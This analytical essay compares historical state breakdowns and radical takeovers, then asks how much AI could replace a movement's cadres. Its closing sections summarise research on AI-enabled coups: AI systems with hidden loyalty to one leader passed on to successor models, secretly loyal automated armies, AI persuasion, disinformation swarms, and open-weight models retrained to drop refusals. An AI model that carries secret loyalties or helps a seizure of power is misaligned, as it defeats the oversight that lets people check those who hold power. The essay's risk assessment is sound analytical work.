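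In El Salvador, the well-organized guerrillas of the FMLN could not take the capital by force from an army that kept fighting. The FMLN, an alliance of five left-wing groups, had perhaps 10,000 fighters at its peak in the 1980s and was disciplined enough to survive a decade of war against forces funded and trained by the United States. In November 1989 its fighters entered the capital and held several districts for days. They hoped for a popular uprising, but none came, and the army stayed loyal and bombed the districts. The offensive persuaded both sides that neither could win. They signed a peace agreement in 1992, and the FMLN became a legal party that won the presidency in 2009.

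### Germany: the moderates had the organization

In late October 1918 German sailors refused to put to sea for a last battle against the British. The mutiny reached the port of Kiel, soldiers joined it, and within about a week councils of workers and soldiers controlled most large cities. The Kaiser lost his throne on November 9, and Friedrich Ebert, leader of the moderate Social Democrats, became head of the government.

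The government could no longer rely on the army. On December 24 regular troops with artillery failed to remove about a thousand mutinous sailors from the former royal palace in Berlin. Ebert's government was defenceless for some days afterwards, much as Kerensky's had been in October 1917.

The radicals were in no position to exploit the collapse. The Spartacus League of Karl Liebknecht and Rosa Luxemburg had at most a few thousand members. Neither leader won a seat at the councils' national congress in December, where delegates voted heavily for early parliamentary elections. The Spartacists founded the German Communist Party at the turn of the year. On January 5 enormous crowds filled the streets to protest the government's dismissal of Berlin's left-wing police chief. A committee of about fifty people declared the government deposed but kept arguing while armed workers waited outside for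 instructions. Within about a week, troops and the Freikorps, volunteer units under former imperial officers, had crushed the rising. Officers murdered Liebknecht and Luxemburg on January 15.

Germany's moderates behaved very differently from Russia's, so the lack of a Lenin does not fully explain why the German radicals lost. The armistice came two days after Ebert took office, and elections followed within ten weeks, so the radicals could not campaign for peace or complain that elections were being delayed. The Social Democrats had a mass party and close ties to the unions, and won 38% of the vote. They were also willing to use right-wing officers against other socialists. Even a larger and better-run Communist Party would have faced an organized rival with more supporters and weapons.

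### Hungary: power from a prison cell

Béla Kun's Hungarian Communists come closest to being a weak movement that took power because the state had collapsed. Kun founded the party in November 1918 after returning from captivity in Russia. The old Habsburg army was breaking up, and Mihály Károlyi's liberal government had sent many of the remaining troops home. The police jailed Kun in February 1919.

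On March 20 the victorious Allies ordered Hungary to withdraw from more territory. Károlyi's government refused and resigned. The Social Democrats, whose unions had several hundred thousand members, did not want to govern alone and hoped for help from Soviet Russia. They negotiated a merger with Kun, who was in prison, and proclaimed a soviet republic the next day. Kun's party was four months old, had a few tens of thousands of members at most, and came to power without breaking the army, storming a building or beating its main rival.

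The republic lasted 133 days. Its new Red Army did well against Czechoslovak forces in May and June, but Kun gave up the ground it had taken in return for an Allied promise that Romania would also withdraw, and Romania did not. He also alienated peasants by turning the large estates into state farms, whereas Lenin had let Russian peasants divide estates among themselves. Kun's army fell apart when its July offensive failed, and Romanian troops entered Budapest in early August.

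Kun had both few cadres and hostile neighbours, so it is impossible to tell from this case which brought him down. Russia was large enough that the Bolsheviks could lose a great deal of territory and still have time to build an army, but Hungary was too small for that. Still, Kun's rise shows that a small party can sometimes take office with hardly any organization if a stronger rival invites it into government.

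### Somalia: fifteen years without a successor

President Mohamed Siad Barre fled Mogadishu in January 1991, as rebel groups from several clans closed in on a disintegrating army. The United Somali Congress, which took the city, split between two leaders, and their war destroyed much of Mogadishu. The north-west declared independence. Each militia could recruit within its own clan but had little to offer other clans.

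Somalia did have a radical movement, al-Itihaad al-Islamiya, an Islamist group that wanted to replace clan politics with religious rule. It tried to hold two ports in 1991 and 1992, but clan militias drove it out of both. The state's collapse gave everyone the same opportunity, and the clans already had men and guns.

The closest parallel to the Taliban was the movement of local Islamic courts in Somalia. With support from businessmen who wanted safe roads, the courts beat Mogadishu's warlords in June 2006 and then took over most of the south. They removed roadblocks and reopened the port and airport. In December Ethiopia invaded and expelled them within weeks. Both movements had promised to end robbery on the roads, but the Taliban had Pakistan's help. The neighbours' reactions may therefore explain as much of the difference in outcome as anything the two movements did. One of the courts'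 successors, al-Shabaab, later held much of the south but could not take the capital from African Union troops.

### Syria: an organized movement and a hollow army

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, or HTS, grew out of Jabhat al-Nusra, al-Qaida's former branch in Syria. From 2017 it ran most of the north-western province of Idlib through a civilian body called the Salvation Government, which collected taxes and customs duties, ran courts, and administered services for a population that reached at least three million. Turkish troops in the province made a full assault by the Syrian government risky, which gave HTS years to train officers and merge units.

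Estimates of Hayat Tahrir al-Sham's strength in late 2024 run from about 10,000 to 30,000 fighters, not counting allied groups, while the Syrian government's forces had about 170,000 men on paper. Many conscripts earned less than $30 a month, and some paid their officers to let them stay at home. The same army had been close to defeat in 2015, when Russian aircraft rescued it. By November 2024 Russia was busy in Ukraine, and Israel had badly damaged Hezbollah, the Lebanese group that had supplied many of President Bashar al-Assad's best infantry.

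HTS and its allies attacked on November 27. They took most of Aleppo within three days, Hama on December 5 and Homs on the night of December 7. Assad fled to Moscow on December 8. HTS's drone unit, the Shaheen Brigades, struck armoured vehicles and officers behind the front with cheap explosive drones, many of them home-made. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported that Ukrainian intelligence had also sent about 150 drones and 20 operators. The drones made it dangerous for commanders to rally their men, but drones alone are unlikely to have defeated the army. It fought seriously for a few days around Hama and hardly at all after that, while armies elsewhere have kept fighting against far more drones.

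It is hard to say exactly when the Syrian army stopped obeying, because the front had barely moved since a ceasefire in March 2020 and nobody had tested the army. The end is better documented. Rebels from the south, who were not under HTS's command, reached Damascus first, but HTS formed the government. Within two days it installed the head of the Salvation Government as caretaker prime minister, and other ministers came with him from Idlib. HTS's leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became interim president in January 2025.

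The southern rebels faced the same collapsing state as HTS and had a shorter route to the capital, but they had no national leader and no administration ready to take over. This is the closest recent comparison of two contenders in one collapse, although HTS was also the larger force and had won the decisive battles.

### Nepal: a government falls and nobody seizes power

In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms. Young people who were already angry about corruption protested on September 8, and police shot 19 of them dead. The next day crowds burned the parliament, the supreme court and the government's main offices, thousands of prisoners escaped, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

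The protesters had no party and no agreed leader. Tens of thousands of them debated what to do next on Discord, a chat platform mostly for video gamers, and a poll there favoured Sushila Karki, a former chief justice. She became interim prime minister on September 12, after talks among protesters, the president and the army chief. Elections were due the following March.

The police had largely given up, but the army stayed under its own commanders. It put soldiers on the streets the night Oli resigned and hosted the talks. Its position resembled that of the French troops in Paris in February 1848, who let one government fall and later defended another. A disciplined radical party might have gained more in those two days, but it would have had to deal with an army that could still refuse its demands. The protesters got much of what they wanted, since few of them were trying to govern.

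### Did the 2026 war break the Iranian state?

Iran's government came under harsher pressure than the Shah ever did. Protests over economic hardship peaked in January 2026, and the security forces ended them by killing thousands of people, according to rights groups. On February 28 the United States and Israel began bombing the country and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. President Trump told the Revolutionary Guards to lay down their weapons and Iranians to take over their government.

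*Why the Islamic Republic Still Stands* (Asadzade, 2026) found no credible reports of significant defections from the Guards or the military leadership in the war's first weeks, and no mass demonstrations against the government. The bombing had targeted the Guards, the police and the Basij militia, the forces that would have to put down an uprising. Government supporters still rallied every day, and Basij members patrolled neighbourhoods.

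Asadzade attributes this to the Islamic Republic's division of power among the Guards, the clergy, the courts and other bodies, which lets it survive the loss of one leader. The Shah's generals could not agree on anything after he left in 1979, whereas the commanders in 2026 continued to give orders after losing their leader in an air raid. Asadzade also thinks the bombing of civilian areas made people put safety first, and that Trump's remarks about Iran's postwar map raised fears of partition. Security forces had beaten one woman at earlier protests, but she joined a pro-government rally, without a headscarf, because she thought a civil movement would be impossible in an occupied country.

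The outcome was the same months later. By June the two sides had made a deal, and Pakistan Today's *War leaves Iran leadership intact amid split opposition* (2026) reported more infighting among the exiles than before. Reza Pahlavi, the last shah's son, had not united them. An internet blackout could have hidden small defections, but not the loss of a city or a division.

Armed groups on Iran's borders did benefit. In March the conflict-data group ACLED (2026) thought Kurdish fighters might soon open a front from Iraq. Trump said in April that Washington had tried to send weapons to protesters through Kurdish intermediaries, though Kurdish leaders denied receiving any. RFE/RL's *Iran's Security Challenges Compounded By Rising Domestic Insurgency* described a spate of attacks in Sistan-Baluchistan, a south-eastern province that is among the country's poorest. Gooya News (2026), summarizing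 a November Wall Street Journal report, gives ACLED's count of nearly 120 violent incidents there since January, the most in at least a decade. More than half came after the start of September, at a rate of about five a week, compared with fewer than two a week before.

Several Baluch groups have formed a coalition, and new Kurdish groups say they want to avenge those killed in January and overthrow the government. None of this amounts to a state breakdown, because the government still staffs the patrols and police stations that the attackers are ambushing. The war weakened Iran but did not create an opportunity that any movement could use.

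### How far JNIM has got in Mali

Mali is the current case that most resembles Afghanistan before 2021. Jama'at Nusrat al-Islam wal-Muslimin (JNIM), an al-Qaida affiliate formed when four jihadist groups merged in March 2017, is fighting a military junta that relies on Russia's Africa Corps. According to Garofalo's *JNIM* (2026), people join the group less for its ideology than for protection, revenge or help in settling disputes, and abuses by the army and its militias drive recruitment. Mali imports nearly all its fuel, and in 2025 JNIM began attacking fuel convoys on the roads from the coast, which disrupted electricity and schools.

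In late April 2026, JNIM and the FLA, a Tuareg separatist group, jointly attacked the northern city of Kidal (StrategyPage, *Mali Seeks Negotiations To Survive*, 2026). *Mali's Conflict is Nearing Crisis Point. Here's What Comes Next* (Wójcik, 2026) describes the city's capture and JNIM's growing hold on the north. By July, the country was in its worst security crisis for years, according to ABC News' *What to know about the conflict in Mali* (2026), and the Bahraini newspaper Al-Bilad (2026) judged the junta weaker and more isolated than ever, even in its garrison town of Kati, near the capital, Bamako. Within 24 hours in September, JNIM struck a post at the edge of Bamako and hit a military drone base at Sévaré with explosive drones (allAfrica, *Mali*, 2026).

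JNIM also governs. Arab News' *Al Qaeda-linked militants curb their brutality in seized Malian territory* (2026) describes a village on the Niger River where the group's men summon residents to the mosque every few months, tax their crops and cattle, and later hand out food, medicine and animals to the poor. Five years earlier, the same men had threatened to cut the throat of anyone who questioned their version of Islam.

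Mali's army is still fighting. In October it was conducting an offensive in the north, taking heavy casualties and making formal agreements with militias, according to Africa Intelligence's *With its northern offensive underway, Bamako seeks to bring armed groups onside* (2026). Najibullah also relied on militias, and they turned on him when the money stopped. The army says it put more than 4,880 fighters out of action between May and October 20, according to Journal du Mali's *Situation sécuritaire : l'armée dresse un nouvel état des lieux* (2026). Common estimates before this year gave JNIM only about 6,000 fighters, so either the army is exaggerating, JNIM has recruited very quickly, or many of those fighters belonged to other groups. PressAfrik's *Mali* (2026) reports that on November 21 JNIM attacked at least two positions that the army shared with the Russicans in the centre of the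 country.

JNIM has taken northern towns, blocked roads and raided the outskirts of Bamako, but it has not captured the capital. Nasrullah (2026), in *Victory for al-Qaeda's Affiliate in Mali Would be a Catastrophe*, rejects the comparison with HTS. HTS had a compact territory and one chain of command, whereas Garofalo calls JNIM a federated coalition with limited logistics and intelligence. JNIM also has a rival in the Islamic State's Sahel branch, and its ally, the FLA, wants a separate state. If the Malian army collapsed, a split among armed factions like Somalia's in 1991 would be as plausible as a takeover by one movement like the Taliban's in 2021.

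### How often states break down, and who takes over

Nobody has published a count of state breakdowns together with who governed after each. The existing lists measure neighbouring things.

The Political Instability Task Force is a group of academics that the CIA began funding in 1994, originally under the name State Failure Task Force. It first looked for countries in which central authority had collapsed for several years, and found fewer than twenty between 1955 and 1998. With roughly 130 sizeable countries in a typical year, the average risk that a country would collapse in a given year was below about 1 in 280. These were too few cases for statistical analysis, so the researchers widened the definition to include revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, mass killings by governments, and "adverse regime changes", such as a sudden turn from democracy to dictatorship. A revolutionary war needed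 at least 1,000 people on each side and at least 1,000 deaths in all, with over 100 in at least one year. The wider definition yielded about 135 episodes.

Mark Beissinger's *The Revolutionary City* (2022) counts 345 revolutionary episodes between 1900 and 2014, or three a year, whether or not the government fell. It defines an episode as a mass siege of a government by its own people, with at least a thousand civilians taking part, that aims to change the regime and bring about substantial political or social change. Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way's *Revolution and Dictatorship* (2022) lists only 20 autocracies since 1900 that came out of a violent revolution and set about transforming society.

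| List | What it counts | Period | Number | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task Force, narrow definition | Central authority collapsed for several years | 1955–98 | Fewer than 20 | Omits brief collapses |
| Task Force, wide definition | Wars, mass killings and adverse regime changes | 1955–98 | About 135 | Most are not collapses |
| Beissinger | Mass sieges of governments | 1900–2014 | 345 | Omits collapses without a siege |
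| Levitsky and Way | Revolutionary autocracies | Since 1900 | 20 | Successes only |

Dividing 20 by 345 suggests that about one siege in seventeen ends with radicals building a dictatorship, however short-lived. This is only a rough estimate, because the two lists use different definitions and many of Beissinger's movements wanted elections rather than a new social order.

The share of collapses that end in radical rule is harder still to estimate. A definition that requires several years of collapse would make radicals look less successful than they are, because it leaves out movements that took power quickly, as Khomeini's did. Starting from successful revolutions makes them look more successful than they are. A proper count would have to include every case in which an army stopped obeying its government. One such case is Albania in 1997, where soldiers deserted and crowds looted the armouries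 after a financial collapse, but an election resolved the crisis within months.

The Task Force's research does offer some evidence about causes. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues distinguished countries that were two years from instability from those that were not with over 80% accuracy. They used each country's type of regime, its infant mortality, whether several of its neighbours were at war, and whether the state discriminated against a minority. None of these factors describes a movement's size or skill. However, because instability is rare, most of the warnings are false alarms even at this accuracy. Suppose instability begins in 20 of 1,000 country-years. A model that is right 80% of the time flags 16 of those 20, along with 196 of the other 980, so only about one warning in thirteen is correct. The model also predicts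 instability in general, and most instability stops well short of an army's collapse.

### The five takeovers side by side

| Takeover | When the army stopped obeying | Movement's size then | Size at the takeover | Outside support | Main rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 1917 | February–April 1917 in Petrograd | About 24,000 members in February by the party's own count; other estimates run from 10,000 to 45,000 | About 350,000 members | Germany let Lenin travel home; no foreign army | Socialist Revolutionaries, Mensheviks |
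| Cambodia, 1975 | Never as a whole; it lost provinces from 1970 | A few thousand fighters at most in 1970 | About 60,000 regulars | North Vietnam, then mainly China | Sihanouk's supporters, communists returning from Hanoi |
| Iran, 1979 | December 1978–February 1979 | Millions of marchers; core unknown | Much the same | No major sponsor | Liberals, the armed left, other clerics |
| Afghanistan, 1996 | April 1992 | Did not exist | No firm figure; 25,000 reported in early 1995 | Pakistan | Massoud and Rabbani, Hekmatyar, Dostum |
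| Afghanistan, 2021 | Garrison by garrison, May–August 2021 | About 60,000 full-time fighters, plus militias | No later count | Sanctuary in Pakistan | No other group able to take Kabul |

The evidence supports the claim that breakdown is necessary, though only in a weaker form than its supporters usually give it. None of the five movements took the capital from an army still able and willing to defend the government, and neither the PKI nor the FMLN managed to. But Cambodia's army mostly obeyed and lost, so "breakdown" has to include defeat, and the claim then means little more than that the side that loses the war loses power. The more interesting version, in which the army fails before the movement is strong, fits Russia and the Taliban's first victory. In Iran and in Afghanistan in 2021, the movement was already large and caused much of the breakdown.

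State breakdown does not always lead to radical rule, as Germany, Somalia and Afghanistan in 1992 show. Whether it makes radical rule likely is unknown and cannot be determined from the available lists.

The claim that organization hardly matters after a collapse fits the evidence worst. Cambodia's party beat a more popular prince, HTS beat rebels who had reached Damascus first, and Germany's Social Democrats, with a far bigger party, beat the Spartacists. Other factors also mattered a great deal, including the Bolsheviks' position on the war and Ethiopia's invasion of Somalia. Hungary is the best evidence for the claim, but it supports it only for the first day. Kun needed almost no organization to get out of prison and into office, but he then needed an army that would hold together when the Romanians advanced, and he had had four months to build one.

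## How much would AI in place of cadres add to a movement's chances?

If AI could do the work of organizers, officers and clerks, a movement in Béla Kun's position might need fewer people and less time. Some people think AI could let a small group seize power with no human supporters, while others think extra labour of any kind achieves little as long as the government's army obeys orders.

### Seizing power without supporters

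Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue for a large effect in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that works on AI strategy. They start from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to carry weapons, officials to apply orders and workers to keep the economy going, so any of these groups can obstruct a seizure of power by refusing to help. AI that could do all of this work would remove that obstacle. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise lists a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) among the main challenges that advanced AI could bring.

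Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors. The first is that AI systems in the army and the government could be openly loyal to a single leader. An army that feared a foreign rival might rush to replace soldiers with robots, and a president could argue that the robots should obey the commander-in-chief. The second is hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company could have its systems build a secret allegiance into their successors, which would pass it on to later systems until the army bought one. The third is exclusive access to the most capable AI, which a handful of executives or officials could use to design weapons, plan political strategy or break into military computers.

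The plotters would need only part of the army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other units stayed out of the way. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that if 10% of an automated army were secretly loyal to the plotters, that would be enough as long as the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

This assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025. AI has improved a great deal since, but no army has yet replaced its soldiers with autonomous robots.

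Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the plotters to be leaders of AI projects, heads of state or military officials. Outside movements hardly appear in their report because the risk factors don't apply to them. A president can tell the army to buy loyal robots, and a chief executive can influence how a company trains its models, but a guerrilla leader can do neither. A movement that uses the same AI as everybody else also lacks exclusive access. The three researchers think that if everyone had these capabilities, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could keep it in check.

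Two of the routes they describe, hacking an automated army and secretly building a private one in automated factories, would be hard for outsiders. Hackers would need an automated army to hack and much better AI than its defenders have. The factories would need AI that could design and make weapons with almost no human help, and anyone with exclusive access to such AI would probably be running a leading AI company or a government. Davidson also thinks AI-enabled coups are a more important risk than AI-assisted terrorism, because many people who want more power will already control advanced AI, whereas terrorists with few resources would have to wait until it became widely available.

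In most of these scenarios the state does not break down. Its forces still carry out orders, but the orders come from one person and nobody in the ranks can refuse them. The report therefore makes a strong case that AI could free rulers from depending on cadres, but a much weaker case that it could do the same for groups that start outside the state. Hadshar has since argued more broadly, in an interview summarized by Zershaaneh Qureshi, that AI could give small groups the productive power of millions of people. Whether that would help a radical movement depends on what work the AI would do.

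### What the historical cases imply

The opposing answer, drawn from cases like Indonesia and El Salvador, is that AI labour, like human labour, adds little while the army obeys orders. Indonesia's Communist Party had millions of members, and the army still destroyed it within months. Three million AI agents running the same unions and rallies would presumably have fared no better. El Salvador's guerrillas were better armed but still could not take the capital.

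That is a reasonable inference about the kind of work those members did, but it doesn't follow that AI would hardly change a movement's chance of taking power. Armies sometimes stop obeying, and a movement with more capacity may then do better. AI might also affect an obedient army in ways that party members could not.

### A worked example

Suppose that a country has a 1% chance of state breakdown in any year. One radical movement there has a 5% chance of taking power if the state breaks down, and a 0.01% chance (one in ten thousand) if it doesn't. These figures are made up to show how the arithmetic works. The movement's chance of taking power in a year is then

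(1% × 5%) + (99% × 0.01%) ≈ 0.06%.

The table shows what happens when AI improves one of the movement's two chances and leaves everything else alone.

| What AI changes | Chance of winning after a breakdown | Chance of winning without one | Total chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 0.01% | 0.06% |
| Doubles the chance after a breakdown | 10% | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Makes victory after a breakdown certain | 100% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
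| Doubles the chance without a breakdown | 5% | 0.02% | 0.07% |
| Raises the chance without a breakdown to 1% | 5% | 1% | 1.04% |

Doubling the movement's chance of winning after a breakdown nearly doubles its total chance of taking power in a given year, but only to about one in 900. Breakdowns are so rare that even a movement certain to win after one would take power in about 1% of years. The precondition therefore caps the total chance, but capacity still matters a great deal below the cap. The movement that always wins after a breakdown is about seventeen times as likely to take power as the one AI has not helped, although the state is no weaker.

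The last row gives a slightly higher total than certain victory after every breakdown, because 99 years in 100 have no breakdown. But to get there, AI would have to make the movement a hundred times better at defeating a state that still works. The historical inference is a good reason to doubt that more leaflets and meetings could do this. It says much less about a technology that could fight or turn soldiers. (The example also keeps the 1% fixed, and AI might change how often states break down.)

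### One movement, many movements

A movement that waits thirty years in this imaginary country has only about a one-in-four chance of seeing a breakdown, so its founders could reasonably decide that AI that helps them only after a breakdown is not worth much.

If the world's roughly 190 states all had the same risk of breakdown, about two would break down each year. With one such movement in each state, a radical group would take power somewhere about every nine years. Doubling the chance of winning after a breakdown would make that about every five years, and raising the chance without a breakdown to 1% a year would make it about twice a year. The nine-year figure is at least not absurd, since Levitsky and Way's list of 20 revolutionary autocracies since 1900 works out at about one every six years. The risk of breakdown differs greatly between real countries, so a radical group in Norway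 would gain almost nothing from being better prepared for a collapse, while one in Mali might gain a lot.

The chance of winning after a breakdown also depends on who else is competing, so AI could lower one radical group's chance while making it more likely that some radical group wins. Suppose five groups, only one of them radical, compete after a collapse with equal chances, and one of the five always wins. The radical group wins 20% of the time. If AI makes organizing easy enough that three more radical groups enter, four of the eight contenders are radical. Some radical group then wins half the time, but the original group's chance falls to 12.5%.

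If the three newcomers were moderates, the original group's chance would also fall to 12.5%, but no other radical group would gain the chance it lost. More contenders may also mean that nobody wins, as in Somalia after 1991. We therefore can't reliably infer how AI changes the risk of radical rule from how it changes one movement's chances.

### How much of a cadre's work AI can do

The five takeovers depended on several kinds of work, and AI is much better at some of them than at others.

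| Work | Examples from the takeovers | What AI can do in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | The Bolsheviks' newspaper for soldiers; Taliban films of surrenders | Nearly all the writing and images |
| Coordination | Petrograd's Military Revolutionary Committee; the Taliban's sieges | Much of the planning and messaging, but it cannot make people obey |
| Recruiting | Khmer Rouge meetings in villages; Taliban recruitment from religious schools | Talk to sympathizers, but not vouch for them |
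| Persuading soldiers | Bolshevik cells in barracks; elders who negotiated surrenders | Write the appeal, but not guarantee safe passage |
| Fighting | Cambodia's civil war; the Taliban's campaigns | Some of it, mostly with human operators |
| Holding ground | The Khmer Rouge in the villages; Iran's local committees | Guard a position, but not police a town |
| Administering | Commissars and former tsarist officials in Russia | Much of the paperwork, little of the enforcement |

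**Propaganda.** The best evidence that AI can replace skilled human persuaders comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In the study, AI systems and people tried to change online volunteers' opinions on British policy questions by text. The people included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. AI shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had helped choose the topics and had researched them for pay. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers at getting people to donate money to Save the Children.

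AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited AI to a debater's speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. AI would therefore suit a movement that wanted to reach many people and was willing to lie to them.

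When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had faded from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of the human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading matters for a party that wants to build support over several years, but much less in a crisis, when people have to decide that night whether to go out into the street. The participants were also paid for conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes, and most people would not give a stranger's chatbot that long.

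A movement needs recruits who act, and changing their minds may not be enough. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would sign real petitions after a conversation with AI. In the larger of two experiments, the conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The arguments that changed the most minds were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already sympathized with the cause.

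In Kuran's model of revolution, many opponents of a government stay at home because they think too few others will come out. These are the people a movement most needs to reach. Experiments with petitions do not show whether AI could persuade anyone to join an uprising, because signing a petition takes only a name and an email address, while people who join an uprising risk being killed. AI agents also cannot increase the turnout by protesting themselves.

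Extremist groups are trying to use AI anyway. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported that a user of a pro-Islamic State website had urged supporters to use AI, partly because it is easy to use. RSIS's *When AI Agents Recruit* warns that AI could produce slight variations of known propaganda images, which would get past the shared database that platforms use to recognize and remove such images.

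Besides finding recruits, a movement needs to know which of them will stay loyal. Strict rules and personal sacrifice can show this, as Walter argues, and so can a recommendation from someone the leaders trust. A chatbot can interview a thousand applicants in an afternoon, but an informer can give it the answers expected of a loyal recruit. Applicants have a similar problem, because the account that invited them to join may belong to the police.

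**Coordination.** *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) warns that groups of AI agents could work together to influence public opinion. The agents in such a swarm keep lasting identities, share information, adapt to the responses they get and pursue a common aim with some independence. An operator who uses AI to run fifty accounts by hand does not have a swarm in this sense, though the public may not notice the difference. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines the threat in Africa, finds that the components already exist but that there is no proof that fully autonomous swarms are widely used.

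AI can draw up schedules, translate orders and keep track of supplies, but a movement also needs people to accept its orders. Petrograd's regiments followed the Military Revolutionary Committee because they accepted the Soviet's authority. AI may also be worse at strategy than at persuasion. Davidson expected this in 2025, because training gives a model many examples of persuasive text but little direct feedback on whether a political plan worked.

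**Persuading soldiers** could do the most to raise a movement's chance against a working state, but there is hardly any direct evidence about how well AI does it. Davidson cites Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. AI could send each soldier such an announcement in a familiar dialect, perhaps in a copy of the commander's voice.

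But the announcement also has to be believable. A chatbot could have written the Taliban's offers to Afghan garrisons in 2021, but it could not have cut off the garrisons' supplies. AI should therefore help most where soldiers are already close to giving up, and least against an army that is paid, supplied and confident of winning.

**Fighting.** Ukraine has gone a long way towards replacing soldiers with machines. Its ground robots carried out more than 25,000 missions in August, including supply runs, evacuations and combat, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) describes operators using three aerial drones and two ground robots with heavy machine guns to kill a five-man Russian squad, with no Ukrainian troops nearby. One army corps wants robots to replace about a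 third of its frontline soldiers by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'*.

People still control most of these machines remotely, so a movement that copied Ukraine would need operators and mechanics in place of some of its infantry. It would also need a reliable connection. Many Ukrainian robots depend on the satellite service Starlink, which blocked Russian military use of its terminals in February 2026. An insurgent group could lose its connection in the same way. Robots that navigated for themselves would avoid this problem, but even the latest ones struggle on ground churned up by shelling. Axe (2026) reported in November that Ukraine sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines without soldiers, and that Russian drones beat them (*Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*).

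Insurgents mostly use cheap aerial drones. ACLED (2025) counted 469 non-state armed groups that had attacked with drones in the previous five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) concludes that easier access to drones has given such groups an advantage. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports that separatists and an al-Qaida affiliate in Mali filmed their drones diving at Russian vehicles during a joint assault.

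Insurgent drone attacks are still few. ADF Magazine reports nearly 60 in all of Africa in 2025, almost three times as many as the year before. AI does not explain most of the spread of drones. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Bata and Figueiredo, 2026) attributes rapid adoption in Myanmar to commercial parts, freely available knowledge, improvised workshops and networks that share what they learn.

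**Holding ground.** *Not 300 but almost* (Amir, 2026) reports that one armed, remotely controlled Ukrainian robot held a position for 45 days. But a new government has to do more than hold positions. It also has to search houses, guard banks and work out who started a fight in a market. Ground robots cannot clear a building or a trench as infantry can. Iran's revolutionary committees controlled neighbourhoods because they had armed members who lived there.

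AI could help a new government more with administration than with most of its other work. A language model can draft regulations, keep tax records, answer petitions and explain an unfamiliar filing system. The Bolsheviks had to rely on officials who disliked them and on commissars who often knew less than the officers they supervised. With AI, one commissar could have checked far more orders and accounts, and might have noticed when an artillery officer's explanation made no sense. The Khmer Rouge killed many former officials, and AI might have supplied some of their skills.

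AI would not collect taxes or make officials hand over honest records. It would help only once the movement controlled something worth administering, and it would need electricity, which JNIM's attacks on fuel convoys have made scarce in parts of Mali.

On this evidence, AI mostly improves a movement's chance after a breakdown. Drones have raised its chance against a working army somewhat, but nothing so far suggests the hundredfold increase in the worked example. An army of autonomous robots might change that, if a movement could get one before the government did.

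### Growing in weeks

A movement may need its organizers most in the first weeks of a collapse, when many people want to join and nobody has time to train them. By Shishkin's figures, Bolshevik membership rose about twenty-three-fold between February and October 1917, and the Taliban grew even faster at first. Nepal's protesters had only three days between the prime minister's resignation and the appointment of a successor.

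A good cadre takes years to train and can be in only one place at a time, whereas a movement with enough computers can start another copy of an AI agent in minutes. Suppose a party has 100 organizers, each of whom can instruct and keep track of 20 recruits. If 20,000 people turn up in a fortnight, the party can use only 2,000 of them. If AI answers the recruits' questions, keeps the lists and passes on orders, each organizer might manage 100 people, and the party could use 10,000.

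These numbers are also made up, but they show why AI could matter more during a collapse than before one. Keeping ten times as many organizers would have been expensive and conspicuous in the years when few people wanted to join. AI lets a party stay small until the recruits arrive. Large organizations have long had the advantage of people already in place when a crisis begins, and AI could weaken that advantage.

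The party in this example would still have to trust 10,000 strangers, some of whom might have joined a rival the week before. Many of the Taliban's early recruits came with their teachers and classmates, so they already knew whom to follow. AI cannot create that kind of loyalty in a fortnight, even if it can tell each recruit where to go. It also cannot settle every argument among the leaders, such as the one that paralysed Berlin's revolutionary committee in January 1919.

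### Models that anyone can download

A company that runs its own model can refuse a request, look for signs of misuse and close a customer's account. It loses these powers when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work. Anyone with suitable computers can then run the model offline and retrain it to answer requests it used to refuse.

Armed groups in the Sahel have begun to use AI for the simpler work that cadres do. Dutch Caribbean News' *Are 'low-cost, high-impact' drones making Sahel fighters tougher to beat?*, a reprint of a February report by Al Jazeera (2026), cites the analyst Rida Lyammouri, who said that the groups use offline AI to write training material and press releases and to make images. One of their tools comes from the French company Mistral. Lyammouri added that offline AI can help drones avoid detection and jamming. Press releases are a modest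 start, since an insurgent press officer could have written them without AI, but the groups' tools already run offline, so no company can switch them off.

Even when models are free to download, access depends on hardware. Small models run on a laptop, but the largest need racks of specialized chips and a steady power supply, which are hard to move and easy to bomb. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar estimate that AI companies could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of human-level AI by 2030. A movement with a few second-hand servers could run far fewer copies, probably of a worse model.

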